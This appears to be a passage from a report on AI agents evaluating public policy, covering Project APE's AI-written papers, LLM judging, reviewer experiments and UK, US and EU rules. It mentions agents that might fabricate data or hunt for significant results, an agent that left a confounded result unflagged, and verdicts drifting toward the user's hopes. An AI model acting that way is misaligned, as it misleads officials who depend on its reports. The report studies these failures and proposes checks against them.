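Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) is the largest public experiment in having AI agents carry out entire policy evaluations. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott runs it at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), part of the motivation is that most policies never receive a rigorous evaluation.

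*Project APE*, by Velikov, describes the process as it worked with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Claude Code proposes research questions, which other models rank, and then writes scripts to download real data from public sources. If the data aren't available, it is supposed to move to another question rather than invent them. It runs the analysis, drafts the paper and revises it after several rounds of review by other models, which check the theory, the tables and graphs, the prose and the overall argument. Eleven outside models from seven providers take part. Further checks scan the code for fabricated data and test whether the results replicate, and papers that fail receive extra losses in the project's tournament.

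The agents' choices of policy and research design are closely linked. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, explains that the agents look for natural experiments, such as a law that took effect in only some states. This favors difference-in-differences, which 74% of the AI papers use, compared with 24% of the human papers in the tournament. Only 5% of the AI papers rely mainly on an instrumental variable.

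The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham found a similar pattern by counting words. Nearly 74% of APE papers mention difference-in-differences at least three times, compared with about 35% of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers, according to his figures as reported in Velikov's *AI One-Shot Papers*. Goldsmith-Pinkham worries that the method looks mechanical but depends on judgment. Software can fit the regression to any policy that started in some places before others, but someone still has to decide whether outcomes in those places would have followed the same path as outcomes elsewhere without the policy.

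### The tournament results

The project compares each AI paper with other papers, including published ones from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The judge, a small Google model called Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads two papers without being told which is AI-generated and picks the better one. The project swaps their order to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

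The human papers won 82.9% of their matchups in Li's data from spring 2026. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) collected ratings for 981 AI papers and 41 human ones in April. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, the AI papers averaged 1263 and the human papers 1743.

Li tried to separate the quality of the ideas from the quality of the work. Two models trained on past publication decisions rated a short summary of each paper's idea, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored six aspects of the full paper from 1 to 5.

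| Aspect of the full paper | 912 AI papers | 41 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification strategy | 3.69 | 4.41 |
| Statistical methods | 3.71 | 4.24 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 |
| Explanation of why the effect arises | 3.32 | 4.20 |
| Writing | 4.58 | 4.88 |

Li attributes 71% of the overall gap to ideas and 29% to execution. Each share is a standardized difference (2.23 for ideas, 0.90 for execution) divided by the sum of the two. This split doesn't mean that confounding is a minor problem, because the idea summaries include the proposed identification strategy. A plan to compare unsuitable groups could therefore lower the idea's score as well as the full paper's.

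The AI papers match the human ones on robustness checks but not on identification, which could easily mislead an official. A robustness check might drop a year of data or add a control variable, but if every version uses the same unsuitable comparison group, they can all produce similar wrong answers.

Zampa examined whether the agents do better on familiar subjects. He measured how closely each paper's abstract resembled its 100 nearest neighbors among about 1.7 million economics abstracts. Among AI papers, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity was associated with a rating 45 points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). Among human papers, the estimate was 11 points (−34 to 56), but with only 41 papers, the true relationship could be as strong as it was for AI papers.

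If agents really produce better work on well-studied subjects, officials should expect worse work on a local program nobody has written about. The judge's scores may also be biased toward familiar subjects. Zampa considers this unlikely to be the whole explanation but recommends having people evaluate the work to find out.

### Why a win doesn't settle the question of confounding

The judge's instructions partly cover confounding. They tell it to reward credible identification, even when a paper finds no effect, and to penalize failed placebo tests and violated assumptions. They also tell it to reward novel questions and openness about limitations, so a paper can beat one with stronger identification.

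A larger difficulty is that the judge compares manuscripts, which contain only the confounders their writers thought of. Suppose a state expands job training in the same month that a large car plant reopens. Employment in the state rises from 60% to 66%, while in neighboring states it rises from 60% to 62%. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of 4 percentage points. If the plant accounts for 3 of them, training accounts for only 1. A placebo test on earlier years would pass because the plant was closed then. Unless the paper mentions the reopening, a judge could find the mistake only with prior knowledge of it.

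Nobody knows the true effects of the policies in these papers, so the judge's decisions can't be checked against them. A win means only that Gemini rated one paper above another, and the AI papers' many losses don't prove that they handled confounding badly. Li's identification scores can't show whether they did, because the scores come from the same judge model and would miss the same problems. The judge's training data may also have included some of the published papers or earlier drafts of them.

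Human experts don't appear to have published a systematic audit of identification errors in APE's papers. Cunningham analyzed 651 of them, but he did so by sending them to an OpenAI model, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026). He mainly examined whether the agents search for significant results and how they present their findings. The project publishes its data, code and failed attempts, so economists could check the comparison groups in a random sample of papers against the history of each policy. The catalog entry *Project APE* by bhanneke (2026) notes that the project warns against using its papers to make policy.

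### Human reviewers with and without ChatGPT

Officials often hope that a human reviewer will catch what a model misses. Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment on how well people check published social science, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They divided 288 researchers, ranging from master's students to professors, into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for errors in its data and code, and propose two further checks. The organizers already knew of errors in the studies but had not made them public.

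Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and some were AI-led. People in the AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, data or code themselves.

| Average result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
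| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. After adjustment for differences between the teams and events, the gap was about one error per team, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. A major error was one that could affect a study's claims, such as a wrongly built outcome variable. The experiment doesn't show why the gap arose. People may have relied on ChatGPT to look for problems, or spent time on prompts instead of reading code.

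Human reviewers without AI weren't a reliable safeguard either. Across all the teams, reviewers missed an average of about 85% of the errors that the organizers knew of, and the share missed by AI-assisted teams was not significantly different from the share missed by human-only teams. Reviewers could have found these errors in the files, for instance by noticing that the code and the article used different control variables. An unmeasured confounder isn't in the files, so reviewers would probably find it less often.

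The results for ChatGPT are out of date, because the events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer agents are far better at reproducing results. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and a description of the methods from 48 published papers, without the code or the results. With the three best agents, 85% to 91% of the estimates had the same sign as the published ones. But the descriptions specified the study design, so an agent that followed them would reproduce any confounding in the original. Mathematica's test of survey estimates had the same limitation.

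The finding about people who work with a model may hold for longer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments predate current models, and none of the studies described here tested whether officials would notice a missing confounder in a 2026 model's analysis.

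Models can also find problems that people miss. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) cites Ben Golub, a co-creator of the reviewing tool Refine, who says the tool finds problems in at least a third of papers that have already passed referees at top journals. Golub has an interest in the tool's success, and the figure doesn't separate confounding from smaller faults such as a mislabeled table. Still, it suggests that AI review can be useful even after experts have reviewed a paper.

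### Policy professionals and unwelcome data

Officials' views about policies can also affect how they read a result. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Each person saw a small table of results and chose which of two conclusions it supported. For a random 20%, the table was about whether rashes got better or worse with a skin cream. For the rest, the same numbers were about whether the incomes of the poorest 40% rose or fell in places that had increased the minimum wage. The researchers also randomized which conclusion the numbers supported.

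They chose numbers that mislead a hasty reader, as in this invented example:

| Invented figures | Incomes rose | Incomes fell | Share with a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places that raised the minimum wage | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| Places that left it unchanged | 105 | 20 | 84% |

Comparing the share of rises in each row suggests that the higher minimum wage hurt. Someone who looks only at the top row (220 rises against 80 falls) or only at the first column (220 rises against 105) would conclude that it helped.

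Staff read the skin-cream version fairly well but were much less accurate about the minimum wage, according to the International Growth Centre article *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals*. Banuri and colleagues had also asked people whether incomes should be more equal, and attribute the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's existing views.

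Caution about confounding wouldn't explain why people's errors on the minimum-wage version followed their politics. A careful economist might have found this version harder, because the places in the story had decided for themselves whether to raise the wage, which is a reason to suspect confounding and distrust the table. But people were asked only which conclusion the figures were most consistent with.

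The survey was online, and respondents earned nothing for correct answers, so officials might do better on a decision that matters to them. Their task would also be harder, because judging confounding takes more than comparing two percentages. In a further experiment, discussion among staff appeared to reduce some of the biases.

An official reviewing a model's advice is most likely to miss confounding when both expect the same result. In the immigration experiment, the agent that favored a confounded result did not flag the problem. A reviewer who also favored the result would probably have accepted it too. Someone who disliked it would have been more likely to find the confounding, but also more likely to reject a sound analysis that reached the same conclusion.

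### Decisions traced to missed confounding

None of these accounts of actual use describes a public decision that resulted from confounding a language model missed. The government pilots used models mainly to find evidence, and an official who does that still has other chances to notice a bad comparison. The absence of reported cases is therefore somewhat reassuring about this narrow use, but it is weak evidence that models handle confounding well.

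This mistake is hard to notice afterward. If an agency closes a useful course because of a raw comparison, nobody can identify the people who would have had jobs if it had stayed open. People re-examined California's spending gap because it had led to an allegation of discrimination. A decision to close a useful course or keep a useless one may never get that attention.

Documenting a case would require a saved copy of the model's answer, evidence that the decision depended on it, and a later evaluation good enough to show that the answer was wrong. Agencies rarely have such an evaluation, even for decisions made without AI.

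## Checks for officials who rely on AI advice

An official who acts on a confounded comparison may never learn of the mistake, so it is best to look for it before deciding. The table lists checks in the order an official would use them. Nobody appears to have tested them as a complete procedure. Some are based on experiments with models. Others are reasoned from failures that researchers have observed, but nobody has measured whether these checks prevent them.

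| Stage | Check | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adopting a tool | Planted cases with known answers | Fixed habits, such as always trusting the subgroups | Tested for comparing models, not for predicting results on an agency's own files |
| Before the analysis | A note of the ideal trial, how people got places and when staff recorded each column | Adjusting for the wrong things | Partly tested, on a related prediction task |
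| Before the analysis | A neutral question and a decision rule | Answers that follow the user's hopes | Wording tested, rule only reasoned |
| During the analysis | Total and subgroup figures, balance, overlap | Reversals and groups too unlike to compare | Tested |
| During the analysis | A reason for every control | Adjusting for mediators and colliders | Mostly reasoned |
| Afterward | Placebo test and sensitivity analysis | Unmeasured confounding | Placebo test tried on real data, the rest reasoned |
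| Afterward | Several separate runs | Results that depend on one unusual choice | Tested, but runs can share an error |
| Afterward | A separate critic | Flaws the first model missed | Tested, with mixed results |
| Afterward | A named person who can reject the result | Advice that nobody answers for | Reasoned |

### Planted cases

Four planted cases can expose the most common bad habits, and the job-training table supplies most of the numbers.

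| Case | What the tool learns about the program | Raw difference | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratifying is right | People chose whether to enroll, and the split is length of unemployment beforehand | −14 points | A gain of 10 |
| Stratifying is wrong | A lottery chose the trainees, and the split is work status at month three | −14 points | A loss of 14 |
| No effect | As in the top row, but with different job rates | −24 points | No effect |
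| Unanswerable | Nothing about enrollment or the origin of the split | −14 points | Impossible to say without those two facts |

Three of the cases contain identical counts, so a tool that always relies on the subgroup results will fail two of them. In the no-effect case, 30% of the long-term unemployed and 70% of the recently unemployed find work with or without training. The course looks harmful (38% of trainees find work, against 62% of the others) because 80% of its trainees are long-term unemployed. If the tester swaps the two groups' mixes, the same course appears to raise the job-finding rate by 24 percentage points. A tool that finds the confounding only when the course looks harmful will give advice biased in the course's favor.

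Testers should present each case to the tool as it would arrive in real work: a file of 2,000 records, a separate list explaining the columns, and the question "Did the course help people find work?" They shouldn't mention confounding, because that would be a hint. They should also change the setting and the numbers between runs and keep the cases private. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, recommends checking that AI vendors don't train their systems on the test data.

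One run of each case is too few. If a tool fails a case with probability f, it will pass n runs in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26% after 10 perfect runs and 10% after 30. Even a long perfect record is weak evidence of how a tool will perform on messier data, since models have scored much lower on real studies than on simulations. The check is therefore a good basis for rejecting tools that fail, but those that pass still need to go through the next check.

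An agency needs to repeat the planted cases whenever the model changes. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, warns that developers often update models without notice. It also tells evaluators not to enter personal data into an AI system without explicit approval. Planted cases involve only invented people, so an agency can try them on any tool, but the tool that performs best may not be one it is allowed to use on real records.

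### What to write down before the analysis

The official, or someone on the program's staff, should begin by describing the trial they would have run if they could. HM Treasury recommends a checklist of population, intervention, control group, outcome and time period. For the training course, the description might be "Take everyone registered as unemployed on January 1, draw lots for a 12-week course, and compare the shares in work a year later." Confounding can arise wherever the real program differed from that trial.

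The next sentence explains how people actually got their places, including who decided and what they knew. An example is "Caseworkers offered places to people they thought would finish." "People were assigned to the course" is too vague, because it could describe a lottery or a caseworker's hunch. The word "assigned" may have led GPT-5.3 to mistake the infant health data for a randomized trial.

Then someone has to date the columns. Staff who know the forms should do this, since a model can only guess from the headings.

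| Factor | When staff recorded it | Could the course have changed it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of unemployment | At registration | No | Adjust for it |
| Out of work at month three | During the course | Yes | Leave it out |
| Attended an information evening | Before enrollment | No | Find out why people attended, then decide |
| Keenness to find work | Never | Perhaps, but what matters is keenness beforehand | Estimate how much it could matter |

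Officials can identify most mediators by checking dates, but they will miss some colliders this way. For example, attendance at the information evening comes before the course, but adjusting for it can still bias the estimate.

The evidence for this step comes from Zhang and Coston's tests, in which the newer models wrote much better code when given a plain description of the program. The task was to predict who needed help, and nobody has repeated the test for judging whether a program worked. The notes are still worth making because they take little time and a human reviewer needs them too.

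The official's request should not mention which answer they hope for or whether a similar course worked nearby, since both have shifted models' answers in experiments. It should also include a decision rule. Suppose a place on the course costs $2,000 and the agency values one more person in work at $50,000. The course pays for itself if it raises employment by at least 4 percentage points. Writing "renew if the gain is at least 4 points" beforehand makes it harder for a model, or its user, to decide afterward that 2 points is a success. Claude Code's verdicts drifted most in runs whose plans lacked such a rule, though nobody has tested whether adding one would have stopped the drift.

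The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) encourages departments to register their evaluation plans in advance, in a way that is proportionate to the evaluation. For a small program, a dated file in a shared folder would be enough.

### What to require during the analysis

The model should report the overall result, the result for each subgroup and the number of people in each subgroup. This would reveal whether the subgroups show the opposite of the overall result, though most confounding doesn't cause such a reversal. The model should also report balance and overlap, as Netflix's oci-agent does, to show whether the data contain comparable people inside and outside the program.

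None of these figures can distinguish the two histories of the job-training table, because the counts are the same in both. To tell them apart, officials need the model's output to include a written reason for every control. The reason should be more specific than "standard demographic control" and should cover when staff recorded the variable, how it could affect both enrollment and employment, and how much the estimate changes without it.

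The model should also give a reason for leaving out any column that staff recorded before the program. GPT-5.3 omitted required controls far more often than it included harmful ones, so a rule that covers only the columns it includes would miss the more common mistake.

In Gao and Xiao's reanalyses, a written rule exposed a mistake in a published paper, which is some evidence that such rules help. But a model can produce a fluent reason for using a bad control. The date in the staff's notes is harder to dispute, so a reviewer should compare the model's reason with that date.

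### What to require afterward

A placebo test is the easiest check on unmeasured confounding if the data include an outcome from before the program. Suppose 66% of trainees had jobs two years before the course, compared with 60% of non-trainees with the same length of unemployment. The course can't have caused that 6-point gap, so the trainees must differ in some other way, which could also explain part of their later success.

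A sensitivity analysis should address the decision. An E-value shows what it would take to erase an effect entirely, but an official needs to know what would push it below the 4-point threshold. If a hidden factor raises everyone's chance of finding work by the same amount, then:

bias = gap in how common the factor is × increase in the chance of finding work

In the first version of the table, the adjusted gain is 10 points, so a bias of 6 points would change the decision. Suppose keen people are 30 points more likely to find work than equally qualified people who are less keen. A 20-point difference in the share of keen people between the two groups would then produce that bias (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06), and a 33-point difference would erase the whole gain. The official can ask caseworkers whether a 20-point difference is plausible. If they say yes, as they may well do, the adjusted gain alone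 is not enough to justify renewing the course.

Several separate runs show how much the answer depends on choices in the analysis. The official should set the number of runs beforehand and keep all of them, so that no one can select only the runs that give a preferred result. If the results fall on both sides of the 4-point threshold, the analysis has not settled the question. A large agency could calculate an m-value, but the range from five runs would tell most officials enough. Agreement among runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because every run could make the same error with the month-three column. In CausalVerify's early trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong number.

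The critic should be a different model that can see the staff's notes and the code but has not been told which result the official wants. It should take one question at a time, quote the passage or line of code behind each objection, and report when it finds nothing relevant. The official should also test it on a planted case known to be sound, to check whether it objects to nearly everything, as one model did inside ARGUS.

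Finally, a named reviewer must be able to reject the result without having to supply a better one. The reviewer should read the raw figures and the staff's notes before the model's conclusion. Researchers who worked with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than those who worked without it. Forming a view first might help reviewers catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss, though nobody has tested this. The reviewer could also write down which objections they would raise if the result had been the opposite.

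*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports work by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge, who compared four ways of finding themes in 63 United Nations documents. A scripted pipeline that ran without supervision produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine using criteria they had written. Their judgment still shaped the outcome through these criteria, but a reader of the final report might never notice it. The researchers recommend a written protocol for each product and having an accountable officer sign off on the method. Their test did not involve estimating effects, so it supports these recommendations only indirectly.

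### Wrong answers about the job-training table

Most wrong answers about the table give way to one simple question.

| Wrong answer | Question that exposes it | What the reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| "The course costs 14 points," when people chose to enroll | Who decided who got a place? | Long-term unemployed people were four times as likely to enroll |
| "The course adds 10 points," when there was a lottery | When did staff record the column that splits the table? | At month three, after the course had begun |
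| "Confounding makes this impossible to judge," when there was a lottery | Who decided who got a place? | Chance did, so the total is a fair comparison |
| "The course adds 10 points, and the adjustment removed all confounding" | What did caseworkers know that the file leaves out? | Perhaps who was keen to work |
| Any confident figure, when nobody has explained the data | Which fact would change your answer? | The answer depends on facts that the model has assumed |

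The arithmetic can be correct in every row even when the figures are wrong, so rerunning the code would reproduce them, and a second model might too. Asking who decided and when staff recorded the data takes one email per question, so an official who is short of time should drop other checks first.

### The UK's guidance on AI in evaluation

HM Treasury added advice on AI to the *Magenta Book* in May 2026. Evaluators stay accountable for the process and its results, and can't delegate that responsibility to a model. They should disclose significant uses of AI, including the tool and version. They should check all the outputs or, if that isn't practical, a representative sample. The general rules on quality assurance suggest that someone independent reproduce the analysis and review the code.

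The guidance comes closest to addressing confounding in AI analysis when it warns that AI techniques based on statistical associations alone "cannot establish causality from data". The same limit applies to people who rely only on statistical associations. Identifying an effect requires knowledge of how people entered the program, which a person or a model can use well or badly. Elsewhere, HM Treasury says that matching needs data on all the known factors that affect both participation and outcomes, and that unobserved factors cause bias. An evaluator who follows both pieces of advice will look for confounding, but the guidance contains no test of whether an AI tool can find it.

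The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) covers evaluations of AI projects, not evaluations that an AI tool carries out, so it does not fill the gap.

### US rules

US federal agencies follow separate rules for evaluation and AI. OMB's *Phase 4 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2020) sets standards for program evaluation, including rigor, independence and transparency. These standards apply to all federal evaluation activities, according to OMB's *M-20-12 Frequently Asked Questions*, so an AI-written evaluation would have to meet them. However, they give no advice on checking a model's work.

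The memorandum on federal use of AI has more specific safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as people's access to government programs. Agencies must test such a tool before using it. If they can't inspect the model, they may test it by sending it queries and observing its answers, which is how the planted cases work. They must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

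It is unclear whether advice about a program counts as high-impact. Closing a training course would affect people's access to it, so an answer that largely determined the closure could qualify, even if a human made the final decision. But an official could reasonably say that the answer was only one of several considerations. The memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses covers decisions about individual benefits but not program evaluation. The memorandum also exempts basic and applied research, and it defines applied research broadly enough that some evaluations might be exempt.

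A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for language models require vendors to comply with a set of principles. Under one principle, quoted in Government Executive (2025), models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A missing confounder is surely incomplete information, so an official could cite this rule when a tool gives a confident figure for the unanswerable case. Agencies must also give staff a way to report violations. But a general disclaimer might satisfy the rule's wording without naming the missing confounder.

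The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how agencies should decide whether prompts, outputs and audit trails are federal records. If an agency keeps them, someone could later trace a bad decision to the AI advice behind it.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the Act's list of high-risk uses outside regulated products as exhaustive. For public services, the list covers tools that assess whether a person is eligible for help, or that grant, reduce or withdraw it.

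The Commission includes employment and training services among these. A tool that ranks unemployed people for places on the course would probably be high-risk, even if a caseworker made the final choice. A tool that only advised a ministry on whether the course works would not be high-risk, even though the ministry could end the course for everyone based on that advice. If one system did both jobs, the two uses would be harder to separate, because the Commission treats linked components as a single system when their joint output influences decisions about individuals. The final guidelines could differ from the draft.

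### What the rules leave out

None of these rules requires evidence that a tool can tell a confounder from a mediator, or requires anyone to record, before a model chooses its controls, when each variable was measured.

These checks also do little to govern the quickest kind of advice. Suppose an official types "48% of trainees found work and 62% of other people did" into an approved chatbot, asks whether the course works, and puts the reply in a briefing. Nobody has commissioned an evaluation, so the evaluation standards may not be applied. A US agency might not classify the use as high-impact, and the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't cover it because the question isn't about an individual. A model is also most likely to be given only the overall rates, without the breakdown by group, in this kind of exchange.

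An agency could close much of this gap with a short rule. Anyone who writes in a briefing that a program worked or failed would also have to state how participants got into it and when staff recorded each variable used for adjustment. The rule would apply to both consultants and staff, and the agency could enforce it without proving that someone had used AI.

### Objections to the checks

The most practical objection to these checks is that they take time. Officials turn to a model partly because they need an answer quickly, and they already have many rules to follow. The Federation of American Scientists has found that AI guidance, added to existing procurement rules, can be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate. This is a good argument against making every official run every check, but it is weaker against planted cases, since one central team could run them for a whole government and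 publish the results.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. The research teams described earlier missed most of the known errors, and policy professionals misread tables that touched on their politics. Requiring a reviewer's signature may therefore make someone responsible for the analysis without making it much more accurate. Checks with a definite answer, such as when a column was recorded or whether a placebo test shows a gap, depend less on the reviewer's skill. That is a reason to put them ahead of a general request to "review the analysis".

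The strongest objection is that many programs would otherwise have no evaluation. The UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* describes a continuing effort to improve evaluation coverage even for the largest projects. An adjusted estimate with known weaknesses can be better than the raw comparison an official would otherwise use, and insisting on perfect evidence would protect bad programs as well as good ones.

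An estimate can be worse than nothing if it gives an official the confidence to close a useful course. The Innovation and Research Caucus's evidence review, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), found that most uses of AI in evaluation were still experimental. A sensible compromise is to use quick AI estimates to decide which programs to examine properly. A mistake at that stage causes an unnecessary review or delays a needed one, but doesn't by itself end a program.

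### Matching the checks to the decision

HM Treasury already asks officials to match the amount of evaluation to the scale of the decision. Routine monitoring data may be enough for a small decision, such as a review of staffing, while a national rollout needs much stronger evidence. For this purpose, the cost of a pilot includes the cost of rolling the program out everywhere. HM Treasury also asks for larger samples when a policy is expensive or hard to reverse.

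An agency can use the same principle to decide how many checks an AI answer needs. For a small change that it can undo next month, a neutral question and the two emails about places and dates may be enough. Renewing a contract for a year justifies the full set of notes, a reason for each control, a placebo test and a few separate runs. Before closing a program or expanding it nationally, an agency should use every check in the procedure and involve an evaluator who could have done the analysis without AI.

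Being able to reverse a decision matters because the losses from a mistake add up every year. If the training course adds 10 points, each place produces $5,000 of benefit for $2,000, so 1,000 places produce a net benefit of $3 million a year. Closing the course by mistake would then lose $15 million if nobody reviewed the decision for five years. But if the course subtracts 14 points, each place does $7,000 of harm on top of its $2,000 price, so keeping the course loses $9 million a year. An official who can't tell which effect is real risks a large loss whether they keep the course or close it.

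A better option may be for the agency to assign places by lottery. If 2,000 people want next year's 1,000 places, it can do this and still train as many people as before. With full attendance and complete records, the result would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, which is easily small enough to distinguish a gain of 10 points from a loss of 14. The agency would have to wait a year, at a cost of $9 million if the course is harmful, but it would learn whether the course helps or harms, which further analysis of the old table could not show.
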